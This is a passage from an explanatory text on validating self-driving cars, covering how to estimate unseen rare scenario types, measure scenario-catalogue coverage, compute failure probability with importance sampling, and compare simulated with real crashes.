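A scenario type enters the catalogue after one sighting, but one example is hardly enough to set the parameter ranges of a template. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer samples than a chosen minimum. A developer who wants at least ten examples of each type could then estimate how much driving involves types with fewer than ten.

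### The heavy tail

The Good–Turing estimate does not show whether the missing 0.1% consists of a few dozen types or many thousands. The table uses expected values to compare two imaginary cities that differ only in their rare scenario types.

| | 136 rare types, each one encounter in 50,000 | 1,000 rare types, each one encounter in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once in 50,000 samples | 50 | 48 |
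| Seen twice | 25 | 1 |
| Never seen | 50 | 951 |
| Unseen share of encounters | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Never seen in 500,000 samples | 0 | 607 |
| Unseen share of encounters | about 0 | 0.06% |

After 50,000 samples, both developers estimate the same unseen share. Collecting ten times as much data effectively eliminates that share in the first city but cuts it by only a little more than a third in the second. Each of the thousand rare types in the second city needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of appearing, and seeing all of them with the same confidence would take almost ten million.

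The number of types seen twice helps to tell the cities apart. To estimate how many species a survey has missed, ecologists use Chao's lower bound, $\phi_1^2/(2\phi_2)$, where $\phi_2$ is the number seen twice. It gives 50 missing types in the first city and roughly a thousand in the second, although an estimate based on one or two repeat sightings is very rough. A developer can also check whether the Good–Turing estimate keeps falling as the data grows.

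The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that real traffic contains many kinds of unsafe surprise, each very rare. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a vehicle that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same billion miles will reveal about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different. Fixing every one will raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

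A heavy tail of rare scenario types is a problem for the approach in ISO 21448, in which developers keep moving scenarios from the unknown unsafe area to the known one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of these unknown scenarios for high confidence could be too expensive, even when all the evidence from known hazards is good.

The longer the tail, the more serious the objection. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports about 237,000 scenarios in 40,000 kilometres of German motorway traffic, or six per kilometre. At that rate, three million encounters take about 500,000 kilometres of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, on the round-the-clock schedule from the first section, would cover that distance in about four hours. The same fleet would need about 450 years for a 95% chance of meeting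 one particular surprise from Koopman's longer list. A large company can therefore find types that occur once in a million encounters, but the tail may extend far beyond them. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides, and nobody has measured how far the tail extends.

The vehicle may also handle an unseen scenario type correctly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the tail of rare cases as long and possibly heavy, but notes that not every rare case is difficult, even for a system that never encountered it during development. If 0.1% of encounters are of unseen types and the vehicle handles 95% of those correctly, they produce one failure per 20,000 encounters overall. The developer cannot measure that 95% directly, because the data do not include those scenarios.

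In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts that more training data will solve the problem of edge cases in the foreseeable future. Robotaxi companies already employ remote staff to help vehicles in confusing situations, which Koopman sees as an admission of defeat. It could equally be a stopgap while the companies collect more data. Either way, a vehicle has to recognise that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

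### Noticing a type that is not in the catalogue

Both estimates depend on someone noticing a new type when it appears in the data. With hundreds of thousands of recordings, software has to sort them, and a program that puts each recording into the nearest known type will never report a new type. De Gelder and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, partly check for this by measuring how much of the recorded driving the catalogue fails to describe.

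One study used highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle once. Its catalogue had ten scenario types, such as a cut-in, overtaking, and following a car that slows down. The simplest check is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything the ten types describe.

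A second check counts how many of the surrounding vehicles have a main role in some scenario. A third measures how much of their time near the ego vehicle they spend in such a role. In the second check, 100% of vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead had a main role. The share dropped considerably when the check included neighbouring lanes and traffic behind, because vehicles there have a main role in few of the ten types. None of the types involves a vehicle two lanes away, so a developer who worries about cars swerving across two lanes would have to add a type for that.

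De Gelder and colleagues' fourth measure covers the ODD instead of the recordings. It pairs each of a set of tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left", with each scenario type in the catalogue, and checks whether every pair occurs at least $n$ times:

$$\text{tag coverage} = \text{average over all pairs of } \min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of recorded scenarios that have both the type and the tag of a given pair. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for $n$ = 10. It was lower for $n$ = 100, partly because the data had only 12 cases in which another vehicle moved right while the ego vehicle changed lanes in front of someone. Such gaps help engineers decide what to record next. But engineers also choose the tags, so a missing tag, like a missing template parameter, cannot lower the score.

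The share of described moments is easy to inflate. Adding the type "no vehicle ahead" would raise it from 75% to 100%, as would replacing the whole catalogue with the single type "driving on a motorway". De Gelder and colleagues point this out, and add that false detections can also raise the share. A low share is therefore more useful than a high one, because it shows the developer which stretches of driving to examine.

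### Finer types need more data

More specific types avoid that vagueness, but they are rarer. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues measured the effect by using a neural network to sort three-second clips from highD into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then ran Hauer and colleagues' simulation on each set of categories, again at 95% confidence.

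| Categories | $p$ = 0.001 | $p$ = 0.0001 | $p$ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a hypothetical type at 0.001, increasing the number of categories from 64 to 128 multiplied the required data by almost eight. At 0.00001, the number of categories made no real difference.

The pattern is the same as in the city with 30 types, although Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction with Hauer and colleagues, who had found that the number of known types does not matter. The network learned from 9,841 clips, so a category with one clip has a probability of about 0.0001, and the simulation needs about 30,000 draws to find it again. Once the hypothetical type is rarer than every type in the catalogue, it alone determines the result.

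Part of the extra sampling time is thus spent waiting for categories that the developer already knows. The rest is needed because splitting types makes the unknown ones rarer too. If a missing type makes up 0.1% of encounters, 3,000 samples will probably include it. If the developer's scheme divides it into ten equally common types that each need a separate test, it takes about 30,000 samples to have the same chance of finding any particular one.

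Catalogues with more categories described the traffic better. The network's error in reconstructing clips it had not trained on fell from 4.40 with 64 categories to 2.70 with 253. But its accuracy in predicting whether a car would change lanes stayed at about 86%. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. The categories' probabilities therefore differ from those in real motorway traffic.

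Having many categories doesn't help if they leave out what matters to the vehicle. Roßberg and colleagues' clips contain the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a mattress on the road could form a category only through the way drivers swerve around it. Koopman describes two scenes in which every object is ordinary. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and in the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole. The vehicle should stop and then proceed in the first scene, but in the second it should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign. Both scenes would fall under the same type in a catalogue that included "person beside a stop sign", and thousands of recordings of the first could make that type look familiar.

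Things that people see every day can also be unfamiliar to the vehicle. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. People dressed this way are common on real roads, so measuring how often they appear in traffic would not have revealed the problem.

### Repeated samples and a changing world

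The analysis so far treats samples as independent, but recordings from the same drive resemble each other. Suppose 50,000 samples come from 500 drives, and thick fog, when it occurs, lasts for a whole drive. There are then only 500 chances to encounter fog, not 50,000. If none of the drives had any, the 95% upper limit on how often fog occurs is 0.6% of drives, a hundred times higher than the 0.006% calculated by treating all the samples as independent. The HighD samples also overlap because de Gelder and colleagues used every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. One lane change can therefore appear both as a cut-in, seen from the car behind, and as a lane change by the ego vehicle.

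Repetition makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. If a test car drives past a street parade and records 20 encounters with people walking in its lane, the type has a count of 20 and adds nothing to $\phi_1$, although the car has met only one parade. If every rare type came in such bursts, the estimate would be zero however many types were missing. Pananjady and colleagues construct a sequence that usually repeats its previous value, in which the true unseen share averages at least 75% and the estimate averages at most 25%. Their correction compares each sample only with those outside a window around it. With a window longer than a drive, all 20 parade encounters count as new. The window must be much longer than conditions persist, and that duration is harder to judge for seasonal conditions than for a parade.

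Researchers have been slow to apply such corrections to driving data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), which compares a set of scenarios with the conditions in which a vehicle will operate, still treats each scenario as an independent draw. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their model also needs this assumption, and warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenario types common in the mountains.

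Traffic also changes while the developer is recording it. If the 50,000 samples were spread evenly over two years and a new kind of delivery robot reached the pavements a month ago, only about 2,100 samples were recorded after it arrived. Encounters with it could make up 0.14% of today's traffic and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the data. For a city the developer has not yet entered, it has no local samples, so the formula gives no limit.

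## From tested scenarios to a probability of failure

A developer who knows how often scenarios occur on the road can use test results to estimate risk. The figures testers usually report, coverage scores and failure counts, don't measure risk because they don't account for how often the failing scenarios occur. A coverage score depends on which scenarios the tester ran, and a failure count depends on how hard the tester searched for failures.

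### The probability of failure per scenario

Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario, $\theta$, as the chance that the vehicle fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution. Let $D$ be the scenario space and $p(x)$ the operational distribution, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario $x$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\theta = \int_D I(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

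If $n$ logical scenarios divide the space between them without overlapping, the integral becomes a weighted sum:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\theta_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of real driving that belongs to logical scenario $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that the vehicle fails in it. The table applies the sum to an imaginary vehicle with only three scenario types in its ODD.

| Scenario type | Share of real scenarios | Failures within the type | Contribution to $\theta$ | Failures expected in 1,000 tests |
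|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 90% | 1 per million | 0.9 per million | 0.001 |
| Cut-in | 9.99% | 20 per million | 2.0 per million | 0.02 |
| Child steps out from behind a van | 0.01% | 20,000 per million | 2.0 per million | 20 |
| All | 100% | | 4.9 per million | 20 |

A tester who runs 1,000 tests of each of the three types covers 100% of the types and will see about 20 failures in 3,000 tests, a rate more than 1,300 times higher than $\theta$. If an engineer then repairs the fault that endangers the child, the next 3,000 tests, with the same coverage, will probably contain no failures, yet $\theta$ will have dropped only from 4.9 to 2.9 per million.

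Estimating $p$ takes a lot of traffic data, so *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the dangerous part of the scenario space, ignoring how likely each scenario is. It also proves that the crash rate is this volume weighted by the scenario probabilities. A vehicle can therefore have a smaller dangerous volume than another and still crash more often, if it fails in more common scenarios.

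Safety targets are usually set per mile rather than per scenario. The German motorway recordings in the previous section contained about six scenarios per kilometre. At that density, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals roughly one death per 900 million scenarios. Zhao and colleagues do not settle what value of $\theta$ would be acceptable, or whether a whole trip would be a better unit than a scenario.

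### When random tests reduce risk more

Testing makes a vehicle safer only through the repairs that follow. To compare random with chosen tests on this basis, Zhao and colleagues adapt a 1998 model of software testing by Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini. In the simplest version, the vehicle has one failure region, and a random scenario falls into it with probability $q$. Any test that hits the region reveals the fault, and the repair removes the whole region without creating a new one.

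The chance that $t$ random tests all miss the region is $(1-q)^t$. If they miss, the risk stays at $q$, and if one of them hits, it drops to zero. The expected risk afterwards is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = q(1-q)^t.$$

If each chosen test has a probability $d$ of hitting the region, the expected risk is $q(1-d)^t$. With $q = 0.0001$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the results are:

| Tests | Chance of a hit per test | Chance that the fault survives | Expected risk |
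|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100 per million |
| Random | 0.0001 | 36.8% | 36.8 per million |
| Chosen, well aimed | 0.001 | 0.0045% | 0.0045 per million |
| Chosen, badly aimed | 0.00001 | 90.5% | 90.5 per million |

Chosen tests do worse than random ones whenever $d$ is smaller than $q$. This can happen when the fault shows up in driving that nobody thinks of as dangerous. In ISO's example, a braking system mistakes a road sign for a car, and a search for collisions in heavy traffic may rarely include a sign on an empty road. Compared with random testing, the table shows 37 fewer remaining failures per million when the tests are well chosen and 54 more when they are badly chosen.

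The same formula shows when spreading tests evenly over scenario types is more likely to find a fault than sampling ordinary driving. Suppose the tester gives each of $n$ types an equal share of the tests and, within each type, draws scenarios as often as they occur in traffic. If the fault lies within a type that makes up a share $p_k$ of real driving, $d$ is about $q/(n p_k)$. This is larger than $q$ when $p_k$ is below $1/n$, which is 2% if there are 50 types.

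The expected risk of 36.8 per million is an average across campaigns, and no single campaign produces it. Random testing removes the fault in 63% of campaigns. In the other 37%, all 10,000 tests pass and the vehicle is as dangerous as before. A clean report is the bad outcome in this model because it always means the tests missed the fault. Real developers don't know whether a fault remains. If 10,000 randomly drawn scenarios all pass, they can conclude with 95% confidence that $\theta$ is below about 300 per million. Passing 10,000 chosen scenarios gives no limit on $\theta$ unless somebody knows how the tests relate to real driving.

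### Bugs that appear once in 5,000 years

Real software has many faults, and some cause failures far more often than others. E. Adams's 1980 IBM study, mentioned in the first section, found that most faults in large systems were "5,000-year bugs", which each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years. Suppose a program has 1,000 of these and a single bug that causes a failure every five years. The 1,000 rare bugs together also cause one failure every five years. Repairing 100 of the rare bugs would therefore cut the failure rate by only 5%, while repairing the one common bug would halve it.

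But rare faults matter more in a fleet of cars than on one office computer. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night accumulates 3,000 years of operation every year, so a bug that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation would cause one about every 20 months. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 5,000 years of driving is about 1.1 billion miles. If every failure killed someone, twelve such bugs would match the death rate of human drivers.

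### Importance sampling

Estimating $\theta$ from random scenarios is slow. A tester needs about $100/\theta$ runs to bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. For the imaginary vehicle with 4.9 failures per million, that is 20 million runs of ten seconds each, or six and a half years of simulated driving.

Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution $r(x)$ that favours danger, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the tests:

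$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{r(x_i)}.$$

Suppose difficult cut-ins make up 0.01% of real scenarios, and a tester runs 2,000 tests, half of them difficult cut-ins and half everything else. Within each half, scenarios occur in their real proportions. If 40 of the cut-ins and none of the other tests end in a crash, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated probability of a crash is 40 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 4 per million scenarios. Random sampling would need about ten million runs to produce 40 crashes.

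The correction requires the tester to know $r$, but nobody can write down the probability that an evolutionary search generated a particular crash. The tester can therefore use the search's hundreds of failures in the formula only after approximating $r$.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, a paper on engineering simulations in general, explain what the ideal $r$ looks like. It contains only failing scenarios, in the proportions in which they really occur:

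$$r^*(x) = \frac{I(x)\,p(x)}{\theta}.$$

Every weight is then $\theta$, so a single test would give the right answer. Nobody can use this distribution, because writing it down requires knowing $\theta$ and every scenario that fails. Practical methods try to approximate it step by step. If they approach the wrong distribution, the estimate can vary more between campaigns than one from random sampling.

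### From a simulated highway to whole trips

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, including one that steered by camera images. The simulator reproduced two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five cars around the ego vehicle. Neural networks trained on recordings of real highway traffic drove these cars. A simulation counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below a small threshold.

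O'Kelly and colleagues chose the tests with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. In scenarios drawn from the resulting distribution, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster. These scenarios produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. Since the simulator also ran faster than real time, they calculated that each processor gave a speed-up of 10 to 300 times over road testing.

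In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported a much larger gain from dense reinforcement learning. They trained the surrounding cars only on moments that matter for safety, such as a driver running a red light, and left out the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), this cut the required test miles by 99.99%. The team drove real cars among virtual traffic on an urban and a highway test track in Michigan. This reduction is hard to compare with the earlier figure from O'Kelly and colleagues, who counted events that random sampling would find once in 500 to 80,000 runs, because importance sampling gains more when the event is rarer.

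The Michigan group has since turned the idea into a proposed safety test by an independent body. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with simulated traffic that crashes about as often as human drivers do. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles, and the team adjusts the frequency of these lapses until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. At every time step, an algorithm multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby car might make by the chance that it would lead to a crash. It selects the car with the highest total and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The weight of a trip is the product of the ratios $p/r$ over all its time steps.

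In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the group tested Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's test site. It estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed new faults. In one, Autoware changed its path to avoid a car entering a roundabout and then stayed stuck. Its developers later fixed the bug.

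Importance sampling was hardly necessary for Autoware, which crashed about every 330 miles. Ordinary simulated driving would have produced about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would take about ten million miles to crash 30 times, and the experiment does not show how accurate the method would be for such a vehicle. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so their estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

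The goals of estimating a failure rate and finding new failures can conflict. Researchers at Waymo warn that samplers built around known failures are poor at discovering others. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) fit a Gaussian process to a few dozen simulations and use it to choose the next ones. Their rule favours recordings that resemble many others but differ from those already tested, because testing these most reduces uncertainty about the overall rate. On a set of 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, the method found ten times as many problems as either random or importance sampling. The variance of its estimate was 15 times smaller than with random sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling. The estimate applies to driving like that in the recordings, so it excludes situations the recording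 cars never encountered.

On smaller problems, a good sampler can reduce the number of tests needed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) considers a car braking behind another, where 0.845% of the starting conditions lead to failure. Running a hundred times as many tests reduces the error about tenfold with random sampling, but reduced it almost a hundredfold with importance sampling. The paper assumes that all starting conditions are equally likely, however, so 0.845% is the share of the template that fails, not the risk of failure on the road.

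### Failure regions that the tests never reach

In the example with 2,000 tests, the vehicle passed all 1,000 scenarios outside the difficult cut-ins. Each has a weight of about 2, so one crash among them would have raised the estimate from 4 to about 1,004 per million. A thousand passes show only that the vehicle fails such scenarios less than about 3,000 times per million, so the estimate of 4 depends on the assumption that ordinary driving is safe. Its standard error, calculated as usual from the spread of the results, is 0.6 per million and does not account for the uncertainty in that assumption.

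Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. Their theorem concerns a normally distributed quantity and a system that fails at both extremes, when the tester knows about only one. For example, suppose the quantity is how aggressively another driver behaves, measured in standard deviations from the average. The ego vehicle crashes with drivers at least 4 standard deviations more aggressive than average and, because of an unknown fault, with drivers at least 3.6 standard deviations more timid. The tester centres the sampling distribution on the aggressive threshold and runs 10,000 tests.

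| | Aggressive drivers | Timid drivers |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of failure | 32 per million | 159 per million |
| Chance that a test lands there | 50% | 1 in 70 trillion |
| Typical estimate | 32 ± 0.7 per million | 0 |

The true total is 191 per million, six times the estimate. More tests would shorten the error bar without moving the estimate towards the truth. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many campaigns would be correct, but that average depends on the extremely rare tests that land among the timid drivers. One such test would have a weight of more than five billion and would push the estimated probability above 500,000, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

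Arief and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy method carries the same danger, because it keeps moving towards the failures it has already found. The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may be an example. For the camera-based system, importance sampling gave lower estimates than random sampling at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the estimates were 190 per million with importance sampling and 432 per million with random sampling, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons are not independent, so this may be due to chance. However, the learned distribution of starting positions and speeds had half the variance of the one for normal traffic, and a narrower distribution is more likely to miss a failure region.

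The Michigan method has a related weakness. Nobody knows in advance which manoeuvres a new driving system will handle badly, so the algorithm estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in the vehicle's place. If the software would handle a manoeuvre badly but a person would handle it well, the algorithm has no basis for making it more frequent. Such failures can still occur in the simulated traffic, but the method does not help find them sooner.

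One protection is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the operational distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and every scenario that can occur in the simulated traffic has some chance of selection. Renganathan and Booth use such a mixture and prove that their estimate converges to the true value. They criticise an earlier method for lacking this guarantee, since it could miss isolated failure regions altogether. But the guarantee holds only as the number of tests approaches infinity. A tester who relies on the half drawn from the operational distribution needs about six million tests in total to have a 95% chance of hitting a region with a probability of one in a million. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) likewise warns that importance sampling may not converge to an accurate crash rate when the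 number of tests is strictly limited.

Arief and colleagues suggest calculating an upper limit instead. They train a classifier to enclose every failure within a boundary, even if some safe scenarios also fall inside, and estimate the probability of everything within it. This approach is cautious, but it relies on the assumption that any scenario more extreme than a failure is also a failure. Li and colleagues' junction tests showed that this assumption does not always hold for driving software.

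Mistakes in $p$ also cause errors in the result. If the child behind the van is ten times more common than the developer believes, that type contributes 20 failures per million instead of 2. Even a correct $p$ goes out of date as roads and traffic change. Scenario types missing from the simulated traffic have zero probability there, and no choice of weights can account for them. In the previous section's example, unseen types caused 50 failures per million encounters, ten times the total for the three known types in the first table.

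## How simulated failures compare with real ones

The risk estimates in the previous section all describe the simulated vehicle. If the simulator gives that vehicle better brakes or clearer camera images than the real one has, running more tests makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error. A developer therefore needs to know whether simulated failures also happen on the road, and whether the simulator can reproduce real failures.

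### False alarms and missed failures

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can raise a false alarm by producing a failure that would not happen in reality, or create false confidence by being easier than reality and so missing a real failure.

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
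|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Real failure, found | False alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | Missed failure | Correct pass |

A false alarm wastes engineering time, and it can do harm if engineers change good software to suit an inaccurate simulator. But someone normally reviews a failed run and may notice that the simulator caused the failure. Hardly anyone reviews passed runs, so a missed failure may first appear in traffic. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider false alarms tolerable in practice and missed hazards catastrophic.

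Passes also usually far outnumber failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated runs fail and half of those failures are false alarms, which leaves ten real ones. If only 2% of the 980 passes are wrong, the simulator has missed about 20 more real failures.

Both errors can come from any part of the simulation. The table gives examples for the cut-in by car A.

| Source | Possible false alarm | Possible missed failure |
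|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The simulated laser scanner returns too few points, so the software loses track of A | Glare from a wet road hides A from the real camera |
| Physics | The simulated brakes are too weak | Worn tyres make the real stopping distance longer |
| Other road users | A replayed car behind does not react and hits the ego vehicle | Simulated drivers leave larger gaps than people do |
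| Timing | An overloaded test computer delays the software | The computer in the car is slower than the test computer |
| Missing objects | The virtual road lacks a hard shoulder that the vehicle could have used | A is towing a low trailer that nobody modelled |

Small errors can change a test result. In the cut-in at 15 metres, the ego vehicle stopped 3 metres behind A. The real car would lose that margin if its computer took 0.1 seconds longer, or if its brakes managed only 5.7 m/s² instead of 6.

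Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* named lighting, shadows, reflections and materials as hard or costly to reproduce in simulation. One also described a timing problem that better graphics would not solve. Developers convert and compress their neural networks to fit the vehicle's computer, and the converted network may behave differently from the one they tested.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. About three quarters tried to narrow it, mainly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both image quality and driving behaviour. A developer can therefore learn from this research how to make simulated camera images look more realistic, but can seldom learn whether the better images change which tests the vehicle passes.

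### Simulated collisions and collision reports

One way to check a simulator is to compare its crashes with crashes on public roads. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) did this with DeepScenario, a public set of 33,530 scenarios in which Apollo drives through San Francisco in the SVL simulator. Some scenarios were random, and search algorithms chose others to be dangerous. The vehicle crashed in 1,050 scenarios overall, but the team dropped one because they could find no clear collision in it.

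The real crashes came from reports that companies must send to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports up to June 2023, the team excluded 67 that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving, leaving 282. They could extract only five attributes from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

| | California reports (282) | DeepScenario (1,049) |
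|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Wet road | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Roadworks, obstruction or other unusual road condition | 3.2% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

Most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance, although Song and colleagues did not test their significance. Their chi-square tests, which measure whether counts depart from expected proportions, instead compare the California crashes with local conditions. Only 5.0% of the crashes happened in rain, although 18.6% of San Francisco's days in 2023 had some rain ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$). The split of crashes between daylight and darkness also differed from the split of hours ($p = 0.00014$). These results do not show that rain or darkness is harmless, because nobody outside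 the companies knows when their cars were driving. Counting rainy days also makes the expected share of crashes in rain too high, because it seldom rains all day.

The weather gap comes from DeepScenario's settings, which used two kinds of weather and two kinds of light about equally often and linked wet roads to rain. Other settings could have produced fewer wet nights. The collision types are more interesting because the driving software and simulated traffic helped produce them. But the real crashes involved vehicles from several companies, none of which the team could test in SVL, so the comparison cannot separate simulator errors from differences between driving systems.

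The two sets looked much more alike in a second comparison. Song and colleagues coded each collision as 32 ones and zeros, removed duplicates, compressed the codes to six dimensions, and measured the straight-line distance between collisions. Of the 24 distinct simulated collisions, 17 were identical to a real one. On average, a simulated collision was 0.17 from the nearest real one, while a real collision was 0.68 from the nearest other real one. When an algorithm sorted all the collisions into six clusters, every cluster contained both real and simulated collisions.

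Much of that closeness comes from the method. With duplicates removed, only a simulated collision can be at distance zero from a real one. The seven simulated collisions without an exact match must average about 0.6 from their nearest neighbours, which is close to the real figure. Also, 24 is the number of combinations of two kinds of weather, two kinds of light and the six collision types that DeepScenario produced. Any program that crashed a car in all six ways under those four conditions would have received the same score, even if every crash were a false alarm.

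Five attributes are too few to tell whether two crashes have the same cause. None of them covers speed, gap or manoeuvre. "Rear end" includes both a driverless car hit from behind at a red light and one that drives into a parked lorry. The California reports describe the vehicles' movements, but the team could not extract equivalent descriptions from DeepScenario. LG had shut down the servers for its SVL simulator in 2022, so the team had to work out the collision types from snapshots half a second apart. DeepScenario's first author told the team that cars in SVL could fly into the air after a collision.

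### Comparing failure rates

A developer who can run similar scenarios on the road and in simulation can compare how often the vehicle fails in each. Zhao and colleagues propose a formal version of this check. Let $\hat\theta^r$ be the failure rate estimated from real scenarios and $\hat\theta^s$ the rate estimated from simulated ones. The simulator passes if the two are within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other with confidence of at least $1 - \alpha$:

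$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\big) > 1 - \alpha.$$

In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.034 \times 0.966}{500} + \frac{0.0225 \times 0.9775}{2000}} \approx 0.0088,$$

or 0.88 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the confidence is about 83%, which is below the required 95%, so the simulator fails the check. That does not prove it wrong, because a difference of 1.3 standard errors could easily be chance.

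The developer then doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and finds 102 near misses, which raises the confidence to 91%. More simulation can't help much, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios. Finally, the developer improves the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just passes.

After passing the test, the simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and produces 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for its near-miss rate. This interval describes only the simulator, and the real scenarios alone are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that combining simulated and real evidence properly will take further work.

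For crashes, the check can become trivial to pass. The imaginary vehicle in the previous section failed 4.9 times per million scenarios, so 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain no failure, and a simulator that could never produce one would match that record. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a small real sample and a poor simulator can be wrong in the same way, so a developer also needs evidence about the quality of the physical models. The check also gives equal weight to showing too many failures and showing too few, although showing too few is more dangerous.

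Simulated and real failure rates can also match when the failures themselves differ. Suppose the vehicle fails in 3.4% of scenarios both in simulation and in the real world, but the real failures all involve pedestrians at dusk and the simulated ones all involve cut-ins. If an engineer then repairs the cut-in fault, the simulated rate falls to zero while the real rate stays at 3.4%, so the developer can no longer use the simulated rate to estimate the real one.

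### Repeating the same test in both worlds

To rule this out, a tester has to run the same scenarios in simulation and with a physical vehicle, and compare the verdicts one by one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln car running Apollo 3.5 at a test site in California and a virtual copy of the site that they had built. They tested one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the hesitation lasted.

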